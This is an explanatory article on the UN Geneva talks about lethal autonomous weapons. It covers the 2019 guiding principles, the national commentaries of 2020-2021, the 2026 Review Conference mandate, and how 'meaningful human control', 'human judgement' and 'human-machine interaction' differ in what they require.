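# Human decision-making over lethal autonomous weapons: the guiding principles and the test case of swarms

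## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the eleven guiding principles

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Since 2017 they have met in a dedicated Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles for such weapons. The principles are not legally binding, and they leave open what people must decide and what a machine may do, a question that much of the diplomacy since then has tried to settle.

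### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after activation. Human Rights Watch, in *UN* (2025), described how software takes input from sensors, such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, identifies a target, and fires or releases a payload without an operator's approval. Suppose a crew launches a drone that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with signatures in its memory, and dives on the first match. That drone is an autonomous weapon because the crew chose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of attack. A remotely operated drone whose pilot picks the target and fires the missile is not autonomous, however far away the pilot sits. Whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence does not settle the question either, as the Turkish news channel A News points out in an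 explainer on the talks. The radar-hunting drone could work with a fixed matching rule, while a piloted drone may use AI only to steady its camera.

States have nonetheless struggled to agree on a definition, partly because autonomy comes in degrees. A weapon may navigate by itself but leave the choice of target to a person. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who chaired the GGE on LAWS in 2019, recorded in its *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that delegations found it hard to draw a line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. They largely agreed to concentrate on two "critical functions", target selection and engagement (the attack itself).

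The other difficulty is political, because a definition determines whose weapons a future rule would cover. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an account by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the positions states took. India suggested treating the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive, understandably, since the radar-hunting drone neither learns nor redefines its mission, so the rules might not cover it at all. Russia had argued in 2018 for discussing future systems with "advanced" artificial intelligence and leaving existing ones aside. In a late-night session in August 2019, its delegation went further and insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS at all, because many weapons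 already in service have it. Many other states concluded that the technical argument was unproductive and asked the group to concentrate on the human element in the use of force.

Work on a definition continued nonetheless. In December 2025, the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, the "and" would exclude a weapon that can select and engage a target but needs a person to identify it. According to Burkhalter in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, a newsletter of the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, the parties agreed on a definition and some basic principles in September 2026.

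It is hard to establish whether anyone has used such a weapon. Burkhalter writes that in August 2026 neither the United Nations nor the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, could confirm a case. Activists maintain that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used to some extent in conflict zones. Both positions may be reasonable, because footage of a drone hitting a vehicle does not show whether a person approved the strike.

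### The rules of attack and the "loop"

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs attacks with any weapon. Three of its rules come up constantly in the talks. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

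Each rule calls for a judgement about particular circumstances, and autonomy changes when somebody makes it. The commander who launches the radar-hunting drone has to weigh civilian harm across a whole area and period of time. If a bus stops beside the radar forty minutes later, nobody weighs the harm again. Some delegations argued in 2019 that a human judgement has to be made reasonably close to the time of the attack to remain valid. The United States and Russia argued that LAWS could improve compliance with IHL, for example by applying force more precisely. Precision only partly answers the concern about timing, because a weapon can hit what it aims at even if nobody had good grounds for attacking it at that moment.

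Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- With a person *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until somebody approves the particular attack.
- With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it.
- With people *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation or can step in.

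The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful but imprecise. An operator who approves each attack after glancing at a screen for two seconds is in the loop, but may understand less of what is happening than a supervisor who is on the loop. In 2019, delegations disagreed about whether the law requires real-time supervision. Some observed that many existing weapons do not allow it, and others that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. A bullet reaches that point as soon as it is fired, but it follows a predictable path. The ICRC is concerned that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

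### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW exists to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It works through protocols, which are separate agreements under the main treaty that each deal with a type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Most supporters of new law on LAWS want another protocol. The GGE does the preparatory work for any such agreement. Despite its name, it is more a diplomatic meeting than a panel of specialists, and it is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations.

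The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that every other state wants. The rule also shapes the wording of what passes. When delegates disagree over a term, they either strike it out or look for one that each side can read in its own way. In 2019 the GGE dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report because the United States insisted. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, listed France, Russia and the United Kingdom among the other objectors. Under its 2023 mandate, the GGE was to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the wording.

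The guiding principles contain only what no delegation was prepared to block in 2019, and their vague passages are often the ones on which states disagreed.

### The eleven principles

The GGE drew up ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it removed the word "possible", added an eleventh principle, now principle (c), and recommended the list to the parties, who endorsed it that November. The list below paraphrases the annex to the GGE's 2019 report, with the three principles that concern the human role in italics.

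- (a) International humanitarian law applies in full to all weapons, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
- *(b) People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine; this holds across the weapon's entire life cycle.*
- *(c) Human-machine interaction, meaning every way in which people shape a weapon's behaviour from design to use, should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law; its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the capabilities of the weapons system as a whole.*
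- *(d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, among other things by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.*
- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them.
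- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in the design, development, testing and deployment of the technology.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL.
- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

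Much of the list restates law that states already accepted. Principle (e), for instance, closely follows Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. In 2019 Austria noted that each state conducts these reviews at its own discretion, and that they therefore do little to build a common standard. Principle (h) allows for the view that autonomy may help armies obey the law, and (k) supports those who want to keep the subject in a forum that works by consensus.

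Principles (b) and (d) make clear who is accountable for an attack but are much less specific about what that person must be able to do. A commander can be accountable for a minefield without having any influence over which vehicle sets off a mine, so accountability through a chain of command is compatible with very little control at the moment of attack. Principle (c) relates more closely to the weapon's behaviour, but it lists factors to consider and sets no minimum. One army might require an operator's approval for every shot, while another might limit only the area and hours in which a weapon searches for targets. Both could claim to follow (c), and the eleven principles provide no way to settle the disagreement.

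The GGE affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and they create no obligations beyond those in existing law. Governments still used them politically. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, noted that France and Germany had presented the list as a political declaration on LAWS within their "Alliance for Multilateralism".

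### From expert meetings to the 2026 mandate

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the GGE, which first met in November 2017. (Review conferences take place every five years and can set the direction of the whole convention.) After the principles were endorsed, the group ended its 2020 session, which stretched into April 2021, without a substantive report. By then the familiar options, listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, were a binding treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no new legal measures because IHL suffices.

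The group's successive mandates are a fair measure of how far states moved. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in GGE on LAWS (2022). In 2023 the task became "a set of elements of an instrument", with a report due at the Seventh Review Conference. This was the group's first three-year mandate, as its Dutch chair said in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group adopted that report, including the elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

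Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty had been building majorities in New York, where the UN General Assembly decides by vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS that mandated a meeting on the subject. The vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and approved a text calling for negotiations on an instrument, by 163 votes to five. Hürriyet Daily News (2026), carrying an AFP report, named the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The votes are not strictly comparable because the texts differed, but the stronger text received only three fewer votes in favour, while the United States and Israel joined the open opponents.

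The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC also wanted. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo summary reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

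The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. According to Human Rights Watch, India and Israel had also helped block proposals for treaty negotiations in earlier years. The legal argument against a treaty is that existing international humanitarian law is already adequate. Critics suspect that states developing the weapons want to avoid new restrictions, though both explanations can be true of the same government.

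The talks produced a mandate for the GGE to spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The need for consensus also affected the mandate's wording. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, Thöni told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that participants settled on a milder verb. Press reports give that verb as "develop" or "elaborate". Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

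Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that the way to a binding instrument remained open. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and A News reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate is a real step beyond the earlier ones, because the group's task has moved from "possible measures" to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself. But the states that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028, and the mandate gives them no new reason to change their minds.

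Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as an alternative forum in case the CCW failed to reach consensus. States could open treaty negotiations there over the objections of the United States or Russia, but they could not force either country to join the resulting treaty.

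## How the human role became the central question in 2020 and 2021

In 2019, states added one principle to the list, principle (c) on human-machine interaction. By September 2020 the GGE regarded the human element as its most important agenda item, according to Laura Bruun's account of the 2020 talks for SIPRI. Delegations had long agreed that people must be involved when a weapon uses force, but they still could not agree on what to call that involvement, let alone how much of it to require.

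### Why states agreed on people but not on words

Responsibility was easy to agree on. International humanitarian law binds states and people, so a government can declare that a commander remains responsible for what a weapon does without conceding anything or changing any of its weapons. In his 2019 summary for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, Gjorgjinski recorded a "strong conviction" among delegations that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of force.

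It is much harder to agree on a word for what the responsible person has to do. If a treaty required "human control" over every attack, a navy with a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than its crew can react would have to show that the crew controls the gun, or that the rule does not cover it. If the treaty required only "human involvement", the navy could easily comply, since sailors switch the gun on. A government with such weapons in service or in development therefore has a reason to prefer the looser term.

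In 2019, most states used the term "human control", which had been the usual one since the talks began. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Australia and the United States objected because people can understand "control" in different and even contradictory ways. Australia proposed "system of control", which covers everything from a weapon's design to the training of its users. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its own Defense Department directive. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom suggested compromise terms such as supervision, involvement and authority.

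Austria, Brazil and Mexico, by contrast, thought that legal and military considerations could not settle the matter alone, because ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. By their reasoning, a weapon that obeyed every rule of IHL without a person's involvement would still be unacceptable, so agreeing on a term for the human role would not resolve the disagreement.

States could agree on the term "human-machine interaction" because it does not specify how much control a person must have. It covers both a person who presses a launch button and one who approves each target. The GGE had already used the phrase in 2018 when it examined the points in a weapon's life at which people influence it. Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the removal of "human control" from the 2019 report, which instead used "human-machine interaction" as an umbrella term under which states could continue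 to look for "elements of control and judgement". Principle (c) uses the same term.

### Principle (c), clause by clause

The principle consists of two sentences, which are easiest to test on the radar-hunting drone.

The principle begins with a clause stating that human-machine interaction "may take various forms", without specifying or ruling out any. On a demanding reading, someone must stay in contact with the weapon, for example by approving targets or by watching it with the ability to abort. A more lenient reading would also count an engineer loading radar signatures into the drone's memory.

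Interaction may also occur "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". Because "various" does not mean "all", a state could concentrate the human role in design, testing and the setting of parameters, leave nothing for anyone to do after launch, and still comply with the wording. A state that wants people involved throughout can point to the plural "stages". Pakistan took roughly that position in September 2020, when it called for meaningful human control "at all stages and times".

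The next clause of (c) is the firmest because it sets a result: the interaction "should ensure" that any use of the weapon complies with international law, and with IHL in particular. The clause leaves open whether a person must be involved at the moment of attack, because that depends on what IHL requires, and states disagree about that. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued in 2021 that the law calls for value judgements that people cannot delegate to a machine, as Bruun describes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. On their view, a drone that keeps searching long after anyone last assessed the area would probably violate (c). France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement. On that view, good testing and sensible limits set in advance may be enough.

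The second sentence makes the "quality and extent" of the interaction depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. A drone over a town, where a bus may stop beside the radar, plausibly needs closer supervision than one over open sea. But a government may use the same factors to argue that a capable weapon in an empty area needs no human supervision after launch. The sentence does not specify who weighs the factors or how much each one counts.

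The guiding principles' mention of operational context provides the best textual argument against limiting the human role to design. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) infers from it that at least some of the human-machine interaction has to take place when somebody can take that context into account. An engineer in a laboratory cannot do so, because they do not know which town the drone will fly over. Article 36 acknowledged, however, that "operational context" might mean one particular operation or something as broad as use at sea, which an engineer can design for. The argument therefore works only if one has already accepted the narrow meaning.

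### The mandate for 2020 and 2021

In 2019 the chair and many states wanted the GGE to do more than discuss, so they sought to add "development" to its task of clarifying and considering "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for LAWS. Russia argued that the group had no right to change its own mandate and that the decision belonged to the 2021 Review Conference. The parties added the word in November 2019 despite this objection. Russia also would accept only 20 days of meetings over 2020 and 2021, citing the convention's poor finances, while almost everyone else wanted 30. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021.

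A "normative and operational framework" means, roughly, a set of rules, binding or not, together with the practice of applying them. In 2020, Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States spoke of such a framework as an alternative to a treaty, which they considered counterproductive. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) used almost the same words to call for "the normative framework of a new international treaty". Both sides could therefore support the mandate without agreeing on anything it might produce.

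States had also agreed to use the guiding principles as a basis for the group's recommendations, so anyone who wanted to say more about the human role had to start from principles (b), (c) and (d) and show what they meant in practice.

### The national commentaries

The GGE had planned to meet in June and August 2020, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule. Most states were willing to continue online or in a hybrid format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, partly because of time differences and unequal access to the technology, and Russia wanted to wait until everyone could travel.

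In the meantime, Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the group, asked governments to send him written commentaries on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level", meaning what each country does, or would do, to apply them. Germany had already brought governments and campaigners together online on 1 and 2 April to discuss the principles, after a symposium in Brazil in February, as Geyer and Acheson (2020) report in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum*.

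Counts of the papers range from 23 to 30, perhaps because some arrived late. The governments most likely to field such weapons took part, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, the United Kingdom and France, as did Mauritius, Guatemala and Panama. Nine countries, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, wrote a joint commentary. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, sent a collective paper, and the ICRC sent its own. Brazil also submitted working definitions of LAWS and human control, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

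Kārkliņš had asked about national practice, which suited governments that already had procedures to describe. The U.S. government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes the principles as "a cohesive framework" that can already guide states in developing and using the technology. Finland and France also thought the principles were ready for national use, while the Non-Aligned Movement said they needed further work. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered that the way to put human control into practice was to negotiate an international treaty.

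Kārkliņš collected six recurring points in a paper on "commonalities", which Reaching Critical Will dates to 15 September 2020. Four stayed close to the principles: IHL applies to LAWS, the principles cover a weapon's whole life cycle, states need national measures to ensure compliance, and the CCW remains the right place for the talks. Another was that legal reviews must pay attention to the technology's unusual features. The remaining point concerned the human role, on which governments agreed only that further work was needed to determine "the type and extent of human involvement or control necessary" for compliance with the law, without choosing between "involvement" and "control".

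Kārkliņš's paper and the September discussion did produce some agreement on what human control is like. Bruun lists four points:

- Human control is a means of complying with IHL and not an end in itself.
- How much control is necessary depends heavily on the context.
- States can put it into practice at the national level in a variety of ways.
- It is a process that runs through the weapon's life cycle, and no single action amounts to it.

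If control is only a means to compliance, a government can argue that another means, such as a more accurate weapon, would do just as well. That view is difficult to reconcile with the ethical argument of Austria, Brazil and Mexico that a person's decision matters in its own right. The point about the life cycle supports both camps, because it implies that a single click of approval is not sufficient but lets a state count its design and testing as part of the control it exercises.

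Article 36's *'Autonomous' Weapons* (Minor, 2020) reviewed the same papers, 30 commentaries and working papers in all, to see which elements of control they mentioned. At least 14 raised limits on the time and area of a weapon's use, at least 14 mentioned technical means such as supervision, recall or self-destruction, and more than ten discussed whether users can predict what the weapon will do. Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland were among those that noted that the necessary level of control varies with the weapon and the situation.

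These figures show that governments could be quite concrete when they wrote about measures and left the disputed label aside. Israel and the United States, for example, described weapons as tools for carrying out a person's intent, and Minor grouped this with other countries' concerns about predictability. She cautioned that a government that mentioned an element had not necessarily endorsed Article 36's proposals or its reading of the text. Fourteen papers out of 30 is also a little under half, and a count of mentions hides differences in strength. One state may want a time limit on every attack, while another only lists time limits among the options.

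Minor also disagreed with many governments about what to settle first. She thought states should settle the general principles of control before the devices that support them. A self-destruct mechanism, for instance, can enforce a limit on how long a weapon operates, but somebody first has to decide that there should be a limit and what it should be.

### The session of September 2020

The GGE met from 21 to 25 September, in person and online. Kārkliņš had left, and Gjorgjinski, who had chaired the group in 2019, returned as chair. Delegates from 56 of the convention's then 125 parties took part. Russia had submitted a commentary but did not attend.

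Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, reports that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group. At least 16 of those 30 referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced. The United Kingdom and the United States favoured "human-machine teaming" instead.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, presented the figures as a sign that states were converging on one. The figures show that the vocabulary was widespread, but they are weaker evidence of support for new law. France, India, Japan and the Netherlands are among the 30, yet Bruun lists all four as opposing the start of treaty negotiations at the same session. India, Japan and the Netherlands are also among the 16 that referred to "meaningful" control.

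Delegations also differed on what humans should control. Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force. Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted control over both the use of force and the weapons. Most of the delegations that addressed the point spoke of control over the weapons system, often across its life cycle. The difference matters in practice because an army might control a weapon thoroughly, in the sense that it tested the software and can switch it off, without anyone in that army having made a decision about the particular attack.

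Their reasons also varied. Italy argued that only humans can make the judgements that IHL requires in a specific environment. Colombia and Ireland saw human control as a way to secure accountability, and Ireland also linked it to ethics. The Arab Group worried that autonomous weapons would spread to armed groups.

Several delegations complained that the principles were not enough. Sri Lanka said they were neither meant nor sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons, and Algeria wanted a legal foundation for them. The United States was more satisfied with the year's work. In its opening statement it praised the commentaries as a "substantial body of work", according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), but reminded delegates that their task was to reach recommendations by consensus.

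Russia later objected to the session's hybrid format and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the convention's annual meeting that November, and the parties did not agree on a programme and dates for 2021 until April. Bruun thinks that some states, Russia in particular, may have deliberately used the arguments over procedure to delay the talks.

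Gjorgjinski published his own summary of the session on 19 April 2021, which the group had not adopted. As Human Rights Watch quotes it, he described a common belief among delegations that the law demands "human control, involvement or judgement" when armies use weapons. The "or" meant that a state could accept any one of the three and reject the other two. He also wrote that the use of force must reflect "human agency and human intention", and that people must make the judgements that authorise it. He had used almost the same words in his 2019 summary. The commentaries had added much detail about measures, but the most the chair could report about the human role in general had barely changed.

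### The sessions of 2021 and the Sixth Review Conference

The group now had until December 2021 to recommend something to the Review Conference. After informal online consultations from 28 June to 2 July, it met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any previous year. The new chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, turned the proposals into a single paper and revised it several times during the talks.

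His paper contained specific proposals on the human-machine interaction that IHL requires while a weapon is in use. Principle (c) had left this stage of the life cycle most open, and the group could not agree on it. Delegations returned to whether the requirement should be human control, judgement or involvement. A majority considered "human control" the right standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed it, and the term did not become agreed language. (In 2025 the talks were considering "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.) The group did agree that it would be useful to identify good practice in human-machine interaction, which would not commit any state to a minimum standard.

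Others approached the human role through prohibitions. Support grew in 2021 for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Germany had inspired a version that separated fully from partially autonomous weapons. Several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line, and more delegations came to favour rules based on how armies use a weapon. The ICRC, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Costa Rica, the Philippines and others proposed banning weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The group considered these ideas but did not adopt them.

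States seemed closest to consensus on banning autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with IHL. Such a ban would add little to existing law on the human role. IHL already forbids such uses, and states that disagree about whether the law requires a person's judgement would also disagree about which weapons the ban covers.

Pecsteen proposed two steps. The Review Conference would adopt a political declaration based on his paper, then give the GGE a mandate to work towards an "instrument" to regulate these weapons. He asked delegations to accept some "constructive ambiguity". India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration premature and too far-reaching, and wanted it to keep to language the group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that only repeating the principles would ignore the progress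 of the past few years. States that did not want to imply a treaty worried about the word "instrument". Russia opposed the whole plan and asked the parties simply to renew the existing mandate.

By the end of the last session in December, little of this remained. The group adopted a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had considered different proposals without reaching consensus. The substantive passages meant for the declaration became a chairperson's summary, which carries less weight.

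Informal consultations saved the mandate to elaborate "possible measures", and the Sixth Review Conference adopted it later that month. The text did not include the word "instrument" or set any standard for the human role. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations preferred 15 or 20.

Russia's opposition was clearly a significant obstacle, as many delegations recognized. But Russia's agreement would not have been enough to secure a standard of human control, because Canada, Israel and the United States also objected to the term. Sixteen states expressed their frustration in a joint statement and asked those who use a veto to do so "responsibly and seldom". They included supporters of a treaty such as Austria and Brazil, but also Switzerland, which was not calling for a binding instrument at the time.

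### The criticism that the principles are too general

Article 36 had argued against the principles in November 2019, the month the parties endorsed them. Its main complaint was that they mostly repeat what states had already accepted. No government in the talks had disputed principle (a), that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In Article 36's view, principle (e), on weapons reviews, adds nothing of value. It found principle (c) useful because it connects human-machine interaction with compliance, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

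Article 36 was also concerned about what the principles leave out. Under principles (b) and (d), an army might give a weapon so much freedom to act that its commander is formally accountable for results they could not reasonably be held responsible for. Article 36 feared that people would gradually get used to this, and that responsibility might be spread so widely among designers, testers, commanders and procedures that it no longer fell on anyone in particular. It saw signs of this in papers by the United Kingdom and Australia, which described the human role as a broad system of institutional checks.

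The political objection was that general principles let governments claim progress. France and Germany had promised to work for a political declaration on LAWS, and by presenting the principles as that declaration, they could say they had kept their promise.

The usual defence of the principles is that they had to be general to be adopted at all. The record of the talks supports this. In 2019 "human control" was dropped as a stand-alone phrase, and in 2021 the more specific proposals in Pecsteen's paper also failed. The principles also gave Kārkliņš something that governments with very different views could comment on. Even Human Rights Watch, which thought them insufficient, acknowledged in its *Statement on Commonalities* (2020) that the exercise had led to more substantive discussions.

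This explains how the principles came about but does not really answer the criticism. Article 36 could accept a vague text as a starting point, but objected to treating it as an achievement in itself. The events of 2021 largely supported that objection, as India, Turkey and the United States wanted a declaration to go no further than language already agreed. The introduction to the principles presents them as guidance for "the continued work of the Group", but by the end of 2021 some governments were using them as a reason not to take that work further.

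## Human control, human judgement and human-machine interaction: what each term requires

Governments that use the same term for the human role often want different things from it. In 2020, for example, India and Japan referred to "meaningful human control" but opposed treaty negotiations. A better way to compare the terms is to ask who must decide, what that person must know, when they must decide, and whether they must be able to intervene afterwards. The differences are easiest to see with three weapons:

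- An active protection system defends a vehicle or ship. Once the crew has switched it on, it detects incoming missiles or shells and fires at them within seconds.
- The radar-hunting drone is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack.
- A remotely piloted drone carries a missile that homes in on a target its pilot has chosen.

### Meaningful human control

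Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" rules out nominal control, such as that of an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The organisation's main concern is uncertainty. An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a "target profile", a set of characteristics such as the signal of a certain type of radar. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or even know what it is or exactly when and where the weapon will strike, as Article 36 (2024) pointed out in comments on a GGE draft.

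The people who use the weapon in a particular attack must make the decision. They must understand the weapon and what it might do where they use it. Article 36 (2025) named the lack of a clear requirement to this effect as one of two major gaps in the draft at the time. These users must also make a new decision for each attack, considering its time, place and target.

It is less clear whether users must be able to intervene. Minor called technical elements such as recall and supervision "undoubtedly important, but ultimately insufficient". On her account, a weapon that nobody can recall might still count as under human control if its users had limited it tightly enough. If a weapon is too complex for its users to predict, being able to switch it off would not be enough, and Article 36 wants to prohibit such weapons.

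Campaigners and many states that want a treaty prefer the term "meaningful human control" because it sets a minimum, though not all of them insist on the wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and added that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". The term's weakness is that "meaningful" has no threshold. A commander cannot tell from it whether a two-hour search is acceptable, and Article 36 itself wants users to apply the requirement case by case.

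### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The American standard, set by Defense Department Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They judge whether and how to use force, but need not control every engagement that follows.

The U.S. government's 2020 commentary on the guiding principles states that a weapon should carry out the intention of its commanders and operators to comply with IHL. This requires testing to ensure that the weapon performs as anticipated, operators who are trained and certified, and an interface that shows the weapon's status and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

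Under this standard, commanders and operators must properly understand the weapon and assess the information available to them in good faith. They may decide before activation. They must take feasible precautions, which may include monitoring the weapon, but there is no general requirement that someone be able to stop an attack.

The United States prefers "judgement" because more manual control does not always produce a better result. A gunner who aims every shell by hand has close control but may still hit the wrong building, while a guided shell might hit the right one. This is a good argument against equating control with manual operation. But "appropriate" levels of judgement are at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful" control, and the department that fields the weapon also decides which level is appropriate.

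### Human-machine interaction and human responsibility

"Human-machine interaction", the umbrella term in principle (c), is the least demanding term on all four questions. The person involved may be anyone from a programmer to a pilot, may act at any stage, and needs no particular knowledge or ability to intervene. The term requires only a lawful result, which suits governments that object to a separate rule on the human role. Israel argued in September 2026 that interaction, judgement and control are possible means of supporting compliance with IHL, not stand-alone rules of it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks.

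Every party accepts the term "human responsibility" in principle (b). It means that people remain answerable for decisions on the use of weapons. The American commentary extends it to designers, developers, officials who authorise a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators, each for their own decisions under IHL. It does not specify how much any of them must know, when they must decide or whether they must keep a way of intervening.

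Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control. This is too strong as a description of law, since a commander can be accountable without such control, for example when using a minefield. It is more convincing as a claim about fairness, because it seems wrong to punish someone for a strike they could neither foresee nor prevent.

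### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

In recent years the GGE tried to combine the competing terms. A draft from July 2024 used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", and by December 2025 this had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which included each side's preferred noun. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS.

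The December draft, which the GGE on LAWS had agreed only provisionally, answered some of the four questions. It required a human to assess the legal obligations, and those responsible for using the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. The weapon had to allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself, so a timer could replace a person who can intervene. The draft left the question of timing open. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the chair had asked delegations whether the wording allowed people to exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target.

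During the final week of talks in 2026, In den Bosch proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer applied to both nouns. Pakistan warned that the new version might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway called even the old version "a major concession", and wanted a text under which people could impose their judgements on the weapon. The United Kingdom supported the change because a state controls its forces through many mechanisms, only some of which are human. In its view, the judgement must remain human. Israel thought the old phrase suggested continuous control.

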